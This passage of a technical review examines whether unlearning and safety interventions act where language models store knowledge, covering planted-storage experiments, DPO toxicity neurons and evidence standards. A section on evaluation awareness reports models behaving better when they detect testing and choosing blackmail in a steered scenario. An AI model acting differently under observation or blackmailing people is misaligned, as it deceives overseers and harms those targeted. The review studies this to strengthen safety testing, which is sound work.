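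3. Unlearn those questions by changing either the vectors that had learned them or an equally large random set that had not.

To compare the results fairly, they needed a measure of both what a model forgets and what it keeps. They started from extraction strength, which is high if the model can finish an answer after seeing only a little of it. They then blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, producing models that had forgotten progressively more. The score is the area under the curve that plots how much other knowledge each blend kept against how much it had forgotten of what it was meant to forget. A model that could forget everything it should without losing anything else would score 1.

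| Unlearning method | Llama, random vectors | Llama, true vectors | OLMo, random vectors | OLMo, true vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The first three methods train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted questions towards a random direction. The true vectors did better than the random ones in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. No difference was close to statistical significance (all p-values were above 0.3), either in these comparisons or on a second measure of how much the models had forgotten once their general usefulness had fallen by 5%. Five repetitions could miss a small benefit but would have revealed a large one. The result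 was similar with invented personal records, where the true vectors scored 0.482 and the random ones 0.473.

Unlearning methods that train on the model's answers might not make good use of the right location, so Lee and colleagues tried a more direct objective. They tried to make the output of every MLP block match its output in the model from step 1, which had not yet learned the unwanted answers. Changing the random vectors achieved this about as well as changing the true ones.

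For example, suppose two neurons in a block are equally active when the model reads a question about one of the authors, and step 2 added a vector s to the first neuron's outgoing weights. Subtracting s from either neuron's outgoing weights would undo the effect on the block's output for this question. But if we subtract it from the second neuron's weights, the first neuron's weights still include s. A question that activates the first neuron but not the second would then bring the answer back, and further training that weakens the second neuron might too. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune their unlearned models again to see whether the answers returned.

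### Invented personal data in LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues ran such a test on two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on data about 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Each group had its own mask, a random 5% of the individual weights in all but the last two layers, and no two masks overlapped. Text about someone in a group could change only the weights in that group's mask, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change every weight. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model could memorize enough of the data.

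The models had to forget people from three of the groups and remember those from the other three. The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing unlearning methods. SimNPO uses ordinary gradient training to make the unwanted answers less likely. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules of the network to train. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edited the MLP output matrices of five early-to-middle layers that earlier work had chosen with the help of causal tracing. A fourth method, OracleGrad, received the true masks and could change only the weights inside them.

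They measured localization precision by AUC (area under the curve). Each weight gets a score for how much unlearning changed it, or for how much unlearning reversed the change made by planting. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from inside the three masks has a higher score than one from outside. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect precision would give 1. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable result for each method.

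These are the results for email addresses. Memorization is the percentage of tokens in the unwanted addresses that the model still got right, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | AUC, 1B | Memorization, 1B | Memorization, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
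| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

The precision scores hardly varied between the four kinds of data or the two models. SimNPO never scored above 0.516, so a method can suppress most of the unwanted answers while barely targeting the weights that learned them. OracleGrad scored high because it was allowed to change only those weights, so its results show what unlearning looks like when the location is right.

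The scores of exactly 0.500 are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. Because the masks are scattered at random, roughly 15% of the weights in every large module are masked. A method that works by choosing modules will therefore score about 0.5 whichever modules it chooses, even if it is good at finding knowledge that training has concentrated in a few of them. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within only the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and found it was no better. But an edit like ROME's changes nearly every entry of a matrix, so it could not have matched a scattered mask there either. In early trials they had also made masks out of whole attention heads and neurons, which stored the data about equally well and would have tested these two methods more fairly.

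### When the deleted data returned

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on data about other invented people. The model had already memorized this data, which was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They prompted the model for each of the 100 deleted items up to 200 times and counted how many items it produced at least once.

For email addresses, much of the deleted data returned in the models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some returned after SimNPO, and the least returned after OracleGrad. For the numerical fields, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad. MemFlex succeeded only with phone numbers in the 7B model, none of which returned. The 7B model generally leaked less than the 1B model, but Boglioni and colleagues say this may be because their simple attack works less well on larger models.

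They interpret the results as a link between precision and real erasure. The exceptions weaken this interpretation, because SimNPO matched OracleGrad on the numerical fields with an AUC of at most 0.516. One possible explanation is that AUC measures only whether a method changes the planted weights more than others. SimNPO can change any weight in the model, and a method that changed every weight equally would score 0.5. AlphaEdit left all the planted weights outside five matrices unchanged, and unsurprisingly the data came back. Erasure may therefore depend as much on how many planted weights a method changes as on how many other weights it leaves unchanged.

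### Whether the two studies conflict

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the right location, while in *LACUNA* the method that knew it did best. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole outgoing weight vectors of MLP neurons | Individual weights in attention and MLP blocks |
| Share of units holding the unwanted data | 10% | 15%, in three masks |
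| Where the data to be remembered was learned | In all weights, including the target ones | In three other masks |
| What the true location was compared with | An equally large random location, with the same unlearning method | Other unlearning methods |
| Main measures | Forgetting against remembering | Precision, answers, and return of deleted data |

Lee and colleagues have better evidence on the trade-off between forgetting and remembering, because they changed only the location. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in training objective, settings and location, so its advantage may not come from the location. Boglioni and colleagues did not run OracleGrad with a wrong mask of the same size, which would have provided the matched random site this comparison needs.

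OracleGrad also had an advantage that the true location did not give in Lee's study, because its mask excluded the weights that had learned the data to be remembered, so it could not damage them. Its forget and retain questions also covered different kinds of data, such as email addresses and phone numbers, because some methods had done badly in early trials when both covered the same kind. Lee's true vectors had helped to learn the other 90% of the questions in step 1, so changing them could damage that knowledge, just as changing random vectors could.

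Only *LACUNA* provides evidence on whether deleted data stays deleted. The two results are compatible if changes to many sets of weights can suppress an answer, but changes to the weights that store it last longer. The two-neuron example works this way. Combining the two designs would be enough to test this. The experiment would use the same method to unlearn data at the true location in one model and at a random location in another, then fine-tune both models and count how much of the data returns.

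Choosing weights by location does seem to help unlearning in some ordinary models without planted storage. In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) used the images to be forgotten to choose which weights to change in image classifiers. Resetting and retraining those weights gave better unlearning than earlier methods, including methods that change the whole network. As with editing, this success is not evidence that the chosen weights stored the images.

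### Overlap with retained knowledge

The number and location of the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge may matter less than what else depends on them. Researchers call it entanglement when other knowledge depends on the same weights. *LACUNA* stored the data to be forgotten and the data to be remembered in separate weights by design, whereas in Lee's experiment they shared weights.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tried to vary the overlap directly. They trained six small language models (254 million parameters) on the same Wikipedia text, and used SGTM to separate biology from everything else. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The training had three rules:

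- Articles on biology changed only the reserved weights.
- For a random 10% of other articles, the reserved part was switched off, so that the rest of the model learned to manage without it.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The six models trained with SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Wybitul and colleagues compared the models' final-layer activations on biology text and other text. By three measures, the two sets of activations were further apart in models that had trained with SGTM for longer, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%.

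Next they applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model, without using any information about the reserved weights. They compared the damage to other knowledge once each model had forgotten the same amount of biology. With WGA and RMU, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the most entangled one. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their starting values, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. For subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, the damage from WGA was also about four times lower in the most separated models, but the RMU results showed no clear pattern.

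Together with Lee's null result, this suggests that overlap matters more than location for the side effects of unlearning. But nobody has compared the two in one experiment, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed more than overlap. It probably changed location too, because the rules that separate biology from other subjects also concentrate it in a small, fixed part of the network. Gradient-based unlearning might benefit from that concentration even if the method doesn't use the location. Separating the two effects would require confining biology to equally small parts of two models and letting it share those parts with other knowledge in only one of them.

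### How planted storage differs from natural storage

In a planted model, the experimenter chooses the storage site, usually at random. In ordinary training, gradient descent can build on whatever the network already does well. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, argue that storage that arises this way is harder to isolate. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times, and in a second version added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and removed them, which worked very well for the random strings but poorly for the ordinary stories. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not converge to a solution that keeps memorized text separate from general knowledge.

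Invented phone numbers and licence numbers are more like the random strings than like the stories. A fact about hazardous chemistry is probably more like the stories, because it relies on much of what a model knows about harmless chemistry. Tests with invented personal data may therefore make both localization and clean removal look easier than they would be for knowledge such as hazardous chemistry.

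Planting can also alter the rest of the network. Ghosal and colleagues used gradient masking to confine repeated stories to a reserved set of neurons, and found that removing those neurons made the model worse at new stories, because the other neurons had learned to work alongside them. For example, if the right output for an ordinary sentence is 1 and the reserved neurons contribute 0.3, the other neurons learn to supply 0.7, and removing the reserved neurons leaves the output at 0.7. Something similar could happen in *LACUNA*, where ordinary text kept training the whole model while the planted weights were active. SGTM's second rule guards against this by switching the reserved neurons off for some of the training, and Lee's design avoids it because nothing else changes after planting.

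Natural memories may also be more spread out than planted ones. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a model partly forgets a repeated text while it trains on other texts, then learns it again at the next repetition, and that this cycle spreads the memory across the network. When Chang and colleagues zeroed a fixed number of neurons in GPT-2 XL to delete a memorized text, choosing them from across 47 layers worked much better than taking them all from one layer, except when that was the first layer, where the damage extended to every text. Scattered masks like *LACUNA*'s may imitate this spread better than a planted layer would, but Boglioni and colleagues themselves warn that knowledge in ordinary models may not be localized at all.

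Some evidence suggests that results from planted storage carry over to natural memorization. Chang and colleagues found that the five methods ranked in much the same order at finding planted neurons as at deleting texts that the models had memorized naturally, with the pruning methods first in both tests. A test on planted neurons can therefore help researchers choose a localization method, even if the share of planted neurons that a method finds does not predict how much of a natural memory it would find.

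## Whether a safety intervention acted at the right site

Nobody plants toxicity or hazardous knowledge in a commercial model, so a developer who tries to remove it has no known location to check against. The developer can still compare the model before and after the intervention. Depending on the tests, that comparison may support any of three claims:

- The intervention changed the behaviour.
- The change passed through site S.
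- S is where the model stored the concept, and nothing relevant remains elsewhere.

Tests of a model's output can show that its behaviour changed, but they are weak evidence about which pathway in the network was involved and weaker evidence about where the concept is stored. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found that after unlearning, a simple probe on a classifier's hidden features could recover nearly the original accuracy. Changing only the final classification step brought accuracy on the unwanted data close to zero.

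### The share of an effect that passes through a site

To test a claim about the route, we can run the original model on a prompt, overwrite its activations at S with the treated model's activations on the same prompt, and measure how much of the change appears. If B is a score for the behaviour, then

share through S = [B(original, treated activations at S) − B(original)] ÷ [B(treated) − B(original)]

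If training lowers a toxicity score from 0.50 to 0.20, and the copied activations alone lower it to 0.44, the share is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. The reverse test puts the original activations back into the treated model and measures how much of the change disappears:

share undone at S = [B(treated, original activations at S) − B(treated)] ÷ [B(original) − B(treated)]

The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose two components, a and b, both have the value 1 in the original model, and the treatment lowers both to 0. The result for a depends on how the output combines them:

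| Output | Share that passes through a | Share undone by restoring a |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 50% | 50% |
| min(1, a + b) | 0% | 100% |
| ab | 100% | 0% |

With min(1, a + b), either component can sustain the behaviour, so the treatment has to suppress both, and each scores 0% in the first test. With ab, suppressing either is enough, so each scores 100%. The two shares therefore sum to 0% in one case and 200% in the other. When a and b together carry everything that reaches the output, the share undone by restoring a is always 100% minus the share that passes through b. If a site scores highly on both tests, changing it alone produces most of the effect, and changing the rest of the network without it produces little.

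S can have a high share even if the change began elsewhere. The last vector at the last token, for example, passes on nearly all of any intervention's effect, wherever the developer changed the weights. A claim about a narrower site requires the share for matched random sites as a comparison. An intervention can also be effective without using a special site, as Wang and Veitch showed with random attention heads for truthfulness.

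### Toxic neurons and preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Andrew Lee and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by dampening a few "toxic neurons" in the MLP blocks. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the effect passes through those neurons in four models.

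Yang and colleagues first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the final layer's activations. They then picked the 256 neurons whose outgoing weights aligned most closely with the probe's direction. They also tried a smaller set, the neurons whose outgoing weights promote toxic words. In the original model, they set each chosen neuron to its average activation after DPO, then scored the toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The percentages below are shares of DPO's total effect, and the last column is calculated from the toxicity scores they report.

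| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Toxic-word neurons | Top 256 neurons | Four large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 2.0% (7 neurons) | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 0.4% (3 neurons) | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 0.6% (14 neurons) | 16.5% | 117% |

The paper's headline range of 2.5% to 24% is for the top 256 neurons. The paper also reports that toxic neurons make up under 0.05% of all MLP neurons, but this is roughly right only for the smaller set, since 256 neurons are about 0.06% of the total in Llama and 0.26% in GPT-2 Medium. A share of 24% is large for so few neurons, but it is well under half of the effect, and in Llama and Gemma the toxic neurons account for almost none of it.

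Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts spread over the MLP blocks. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons wrote less in the direction of toxicity, and the others wrote more. They sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups by whether their outgoing weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. In these groups, DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away. Patching all four groups together gave the shares in the last column. Some exceed 100%, probably because the patch leaves out the neurons that wrote more.

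This is good evidence against the toxic-neuron account as a general explanation, but weaker evidence for the alternative. The four groups contain about half of all MLP neurons, and the researchers selected them because they moved in the right direction, so a large combined effect is unsurprising. The patch also holds each neuron at a constant value, which by itself removes information about the prompt. Setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show how much of the effect comes from holding them constant.

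The shares are not simply additive either. In Mistral, patching one of the four groups, roughly 70,000 neurons that point towards toxicity and had positive activations, gave 1.6% of the effect, less than patching the 256 neurons did. If several sets of neurons can each sustain toxic output, as in the min(1, a + b) example, the toxic neurons could still matter despite their small share. Restoring their original activations in the DPO model would test this.

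Yang and colleagues also shifted the activations of about 55% of neurons by 1% each, in the directions their account implies, without any training. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models. Small shifts across many neurons are therefore enough to produce the effect, though this does not prove that DPO works the same way.

The two sides disagree about how DPO works, but neither has evidence that it removed what the model had learned about toxic language. Yang and colleagues compared the neurons' outgoing weights before and after DPO and found a cosine similarity of 0.99. On either account, DPO left these weights nearly unchanged and altered how strongly the model uses them.

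### Comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned

Dividing by the full change in behaviour works poorly for unlearning, because the full change may be too small. If a model has forgotten only a quarter of a fact, one layer could account for 100% of the change while most of the fact remains. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses a different denominator, comparing the unlearned model with a reference model trained on everything except the unwanted data.

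Their method patches both models' activations into the original model, one layer at a time, at the positions where it predicts the answer. At each layer,

erasure = (fall in the answer's log-probability with unlearned activations) ÷ (fall with the reference model's activations)

The final score averages the ratios across layers, after limiting each to between 0 and 1, and gives more weight to layers with larger denominators. It leaves out layers where the reference activations lower the log-probability by 0.05 or less. A score of 0 means that the activations still carry the fact, and 1 means that they carry no more of it than those of a model that never learned it.

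One example is a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer, "historical fiction". The logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into word probabilities, gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. At layer 13, patching in the unlearned model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.30, compared with 1.30 for the reference activations. Unlearning had apparently moved the fact into a form that the logit lens could not read but the original model's later layers could still use.

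Even without patching, the unlearned model's probabilities would have shown that it had forgotten little. At the last layer, where both methods read the prediction itself, the fall was 0.44 compared with 1.71. A fall of 0.44 leaves the right answer with about 65% of its original probability per token.

In a broader test, the score separated 30 models trained on the unwanted data from 30 trained without it with an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.947 for the best output-only measure and 0.927 for the logit lens. It can also reveal uneven forgetting. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for every other type, including names and titles. But a method that just scrambled the activations could also score 1, so Lee, Kim and Jo recommend checking the model's general usefulness too.

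*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test to the reverse test. It used a Llama model that had never learned a set of facts about invented authors, which is what perfect unlearning should produce, and copied in the last-token activation from a model that had learned them. Accuracy on the answers' tokens in the model without the facts rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The starting accuracy was presumably that high because the question and the earlier words of an answer make many tokens predictable. Copying is nearly guaranteed to work at the final layers, so it is more useful to know how early it began to work. The layer from which it worked consistently through to the end varied widely between prompts.

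A claim that unlearning should act at layer 17 may be right for some facts and wrong for others in the same model. Kim and colleagues chose a layer separately for each training example, and trained the layers up to that point to remove the part of the activation that promotes the answer. On one standard test of similarity to a model that had never seen the data, their method scored 0.89 out of a maximum of 1 with Llama-3.1-8B, and the next best method scored 0.54. On a harder version with Llama-3.2-3B, their method scored 0.16 and another method scored 0.37. They report that choosing layers in this way also improves existing methods. This is better evidence for the choice of layer, because their own method also changes the training objective. These results don't show which weights store the facts, since any of the layers below the chosen one could have supplied the answer.

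### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined weights directly by looking for neurons whose outgoing weights promote a recognisable set of words, such as "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". They called these weights concept vectors. To check that a vector mattered, they added random noise to it and asked the model questions. They kept the vector only if answers about its own concept changed substantially and answers about other concepts did not. This left 285 concepts in two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B.

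They then had existing methods unlearn each concept, and measured how much its vector had changed. For comparison, "Needle" is the direct approach of adding noise to the concept vector alone. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers still matched its original ones, where 1 is identical. These are some of the results for LLaMA2:

| Method | Cosine similarity of the vector, before and after | Match on the concept | Match on other concepts |
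|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| DPO | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.964 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| RMU, enhanced | 0.921 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Gradient difference, which trains the model away from the unwanted text and towards the rest, drastically changed the answers but barely altered the vector. The model also used the vector less, as the neuron's average activation on questions about the concept fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after DPO. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly suppress knowledge without erasing it. They also found that some adversarial prompts raise the activations again.

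The vectors are better evidence of storage than activations would be, because the test changes weights and checks for specificity. But a concept vector is only the value in a neuron's key-value pair. Unlearning could remove the link between "Harry Potter" and the vector without changing the vector, by changing the key or the earlier layers that recognise the name. A cosine similarity of 0.999 is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since short fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The fall in activation could mean either that the model still stores the concept but no longer retrieves it, or that it has lost part of what connects the name to the rest of the concept.

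The Needle results also limit the storage claim. Destroying one vector changed the answers about its concept far more than other answers, which is impressively specific for an edit to a single neuron. Yet the answers about the concept still had a similarity score of 0.53 with the originals, which means much of the knowledge must be elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They also chose concepts that had a clear vector, and many concepts may have none.

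### Training the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that the right site matters for removing knowledge. It distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the components that extract it for the answer. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add the athlete's sport to the activations there. Later components move the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. Methods such as causal tracing measure effects on the output, and Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction components, which many facts share.

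To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to make the models give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights at sites chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random. They also fine-tuned all the MLP blocks and, separately, the whole model.

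Three results favoured the lookup layers:

- When the question became multiple-choice, a format absent from the training, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer much more often. Their accuracy exceeded that of the other versions by more than 40%.
- After retraining on the true sports of half the edited athletes, these models recovered about 20% of their accuracy on the other half. Models edited at the sites from causal tracing recovered as much as 63%.
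- Probes on the early layers could read the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, and least well after edits to the lookup layers.

The retraining result is the most persuasive. One athlete's sport gives little information about another's, so if the old answers come back for athletes left out of the retraining, the model must still have held those answers somewhere. The probe result is less independent, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers.

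The advantage was smaller in other tasks. For example, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, most sites did about equally well. Retraining gave a usable comparison only for the smaller sets of athletes, because the old answers returned too easily in one of the other tasks and hardly at all in the rest. On CounterFact facts, which have no small set of answers for a probe to learn, they found the lookup layers by tracing which MLP blocks fed the extraction components. Edits to those layers again generalised best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases.

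These findings are more consistent than they seem with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing did not help in choosing a layer, and with the planted-storage experiment, in which random weights did as well as the true ones. Guo and colleagues also found that causal tracing chose poor sites, and that editing there often worked no better than training the whole model. Their clearest gains were in whether the edit held up under new question formats and retraining, which the planted-storage experiment did not test. *LACUNA* did test retraining, and the data was again least likely to return when unlearning acted on the weights that had learned it.

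Even so, the lookup layers are a broad site, and 20% was still recovered. The results support the claim that changing these layers removes more of the knowledge than changing others, but not that it removes everything relevant.

### Localization maps that go out of date

All of this assumes that the site stays put while the developer trains the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption by mapping the circuits for a task repeatedly during fine-tuning. At each step they measured the causal effect of every connection between components, and defined

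circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect now − effect before training|

after scaling the effects to make tasks comparable. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, circuits moved substantially even for a task that the model had already mastered. Connections involving attention moved more than those involving MLP blocks.

Some of that difference may be noise. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits found from two samples of the same task in the same model. In one experiment, on unlearning biology, the rankings of connections correlated at 0.96 for MLP components but only 0.78 for attention. A map that varies more between samples will appear to change more during training, even if the mechanism doesn't move.

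Their practical test is more convincing. For arithmetic, they trained only the 800 components that the initial map marked as critical, and compared this with training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP. Training the mapped components worked better than training the whole model but no better than training the random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer weights. The map gave a clear advantage only when they took it from a model that had already been through the fine-tuning.

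They suggest that localization looks useful in studies of unlearning because those studies deal with facts, which depend more on the slower-moving MLP blocks. Their own figures support this only weakly:

| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | Other ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Chosen by the map | 0.736 | 0.457 |
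| Copying a repeated pattern | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Copying a repeated pattern | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Copying a repeated pattern | Chosen by the map | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The map beat random choice by about two percentage points on each measure for biology, and by less than one point for copying. The difference between the two is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence for an explanation of a whole field's results.

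Someone auditing a finished model can address this by mapping the model again after the intervention, which is simple but resource-intensive. A low share at the old site could mean that the intervention never worked through that site, or that the behaviour moved to other components during training. A new map can help distinguish these cases.

### Steering a model's awareness of being tested

Developers also intervene on a model's internal features to check whether other safety tests can be trusted. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, its results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Developers can check for this by steering the model with a vector that should weaken its representation of being tested, then looking for worse behaviour.

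Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with such vectors before releasing it in September 2025, as part of the safety testing for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two sources for the vectors. One was a set of sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluations, which had become more active during post-training. The other was the difference in activations between contrasting texts, such as statements that a scenario is real or fictional. Steering made the model less likely to mention that it might be in a test, and sometimes more likely to give misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives the rise in misaligned responses as 0% to 8%.

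That is evidence that steering changed the behaviour. The interpretation that the model behaved better because it knew about the test is a claim about how steering changed it, and depends on what other vectors of the same size would have done. The UK's AI Security Institute investigated this by repeating the contrasting-text procedure from a later Anthropic system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, on GLM-5, a model with public weights. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the work credited to Smith, reports the results for a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

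The team's control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing. One pair differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or bottom shelf. The vector from this pair changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of testing. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it blackmailed no one and often said it was in a test.

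Small changes to activations have roughly linear effects, so it is not surprising that opposite directions have opposite effects. The size of the effects is more troubling, because a researcher who used only the book vector as a control would have to conclude that the awareness vector did nothing special, even though the same vector would have looked highly specific against a weaker control.

The book vector may also have failed as a control because it affected awareness of testing. The model more often mentioned being tested when steered towards the top shelf, so both vectors could have worked through the same representation. Alternatively, both could have directly changed the model's willingness to blackmail and separately changed its remarks about testing. One could distinguish these explanations by steering the model while holding its representation of being tested at the usual value,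 and checking whether the blackmail rate still changed. This form of the reverse test requires a reliable way to identify that representation.

Using many unrelated vectors of matched size would make the controls more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 out of 100 such vectors raise the blackmail rate as much as the awareness vector does. Even if the awareness explanation made the observed rise certain, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. The team also followed Anthropic in steering at every layer at once, so the experiment could at most identify a direction, not a particular layer.

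Other results were also hard to interpret. Stronger steering did not always produce larger effects. Some vectors made the model mention testing less and misbehave less often when it did not mention testing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that awareness was suppressing the misbehaviour. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real differences in behaviour under test, but wants more work before safety claims rely on them, which seems right given the controls.

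In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic makes the more limited claim that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. The information can therefore be read from a location in the model, but there is limited evidence that behaviour depends on it.

Researchers can test steering more directly on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of optional label, to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made it write code during an evaluation as it would in deployment. The researchers knew what the steered model should do, which nobody knows for a model like Claude. Steering the same model with the bookshelf vector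 would show whether that success was specific to awareness of testing.

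## What evidence each kind of localization claim needs

The evidence a localization claim needs depends on how strong the claim is, and researchers have recently proposed several ways to match the two.

### Published audits and checklists

In a pilot study of 186 published claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. In 41.1% of claims, the wording was one rung of Pearl's ladder above the method, typically because a paper described patching results with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". In another 12.4%, it was two rungs above, for example when a paper reported a successful probe as "the model represents X". Strong wording was about as common in the abstracts (53.3% of claims) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so a shortage of space does not explain it.

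Papers that trace activations and edit weights tend to say that a component "stores" or "contains" a fact, when their experiments show only that intervening on the component changes the output. The study that describes this pattern covered 50 papers, but only three were about localizing knowledge, which is too few to show how common the pattern is.

The overall figure depends heavily on the rater. When seven language models rated all the claims under identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The figure also depends on which rung each verb is assigned to, and Joshi and colleagues assign "encodes" inconsistently. Their instructions to raters put it on the counterfactual rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Any standard based on verbs will have this problem, so it seems better to grade claims by what an experiment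 would have to find.

The checklist itself is useful. It asks authors to write down:

- the exact quantity they measured
- the rung their method reaches, the rung their claim needs, and whether the method reaches high enough
- the alternative explanations they have not ruled out
- what they varied to test robustness
- the models, inputs and tasks beyond which the claim does not apply

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) call for every paper with a causal claim to number its assumptions and, for each one, give a test, an analysis of what changes if it fails, or a finding that would count against it. One assumption behind activation patching, for example, is that the patch does not open a dormant pathway. None of the ten papers they checked had a section listing its assumptions this way. They report the same result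 for 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had such a section.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends testing a method on models with a known mechanism before using it on an opaque one. It also makes passing randomization tests a minimum requirement.

### A graded standard

The table below lists the requirements for six claims about a site S. Every row assumes that the author has specified the concept, the inputs, the kind of unit and the size of S.

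| Claim | Minimum evidence | Control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable at S | A simple probe predicts the concept from the activations at S on new prompts | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | With ample data, such probes do no better than with shuffled labels |
| The output is sensitive to S | A saliency score, checked against real changes to S on a sample of prompts | The same score in a network with randomized weights | Real changes of the stated size leave the output unchanged |
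| The model uses S on these inputs | Copying the whole activation at S between matched prompts changes the answer, either by restoring the concept or by removing it | A copy from a prompt with the same value of the concept | No copy at S changes the answer, even together with copies at likely backup sites |
| S matters more than other sites | The best intervention found at S does more than the best found elsewhere, and affects this concept more than others | Many random sites of the same kind and size | Typical random sites do as well as S |
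| The concept is stored at S and not elsewhere | Adding the learned weights at S supplies the concept to a model that lacks it, and removing them takes it away for all wordings, even after retraining on related facts | The same swaps with random sets of weights of equal size | The concept survives without the learned weights at S, or returns after retraining |
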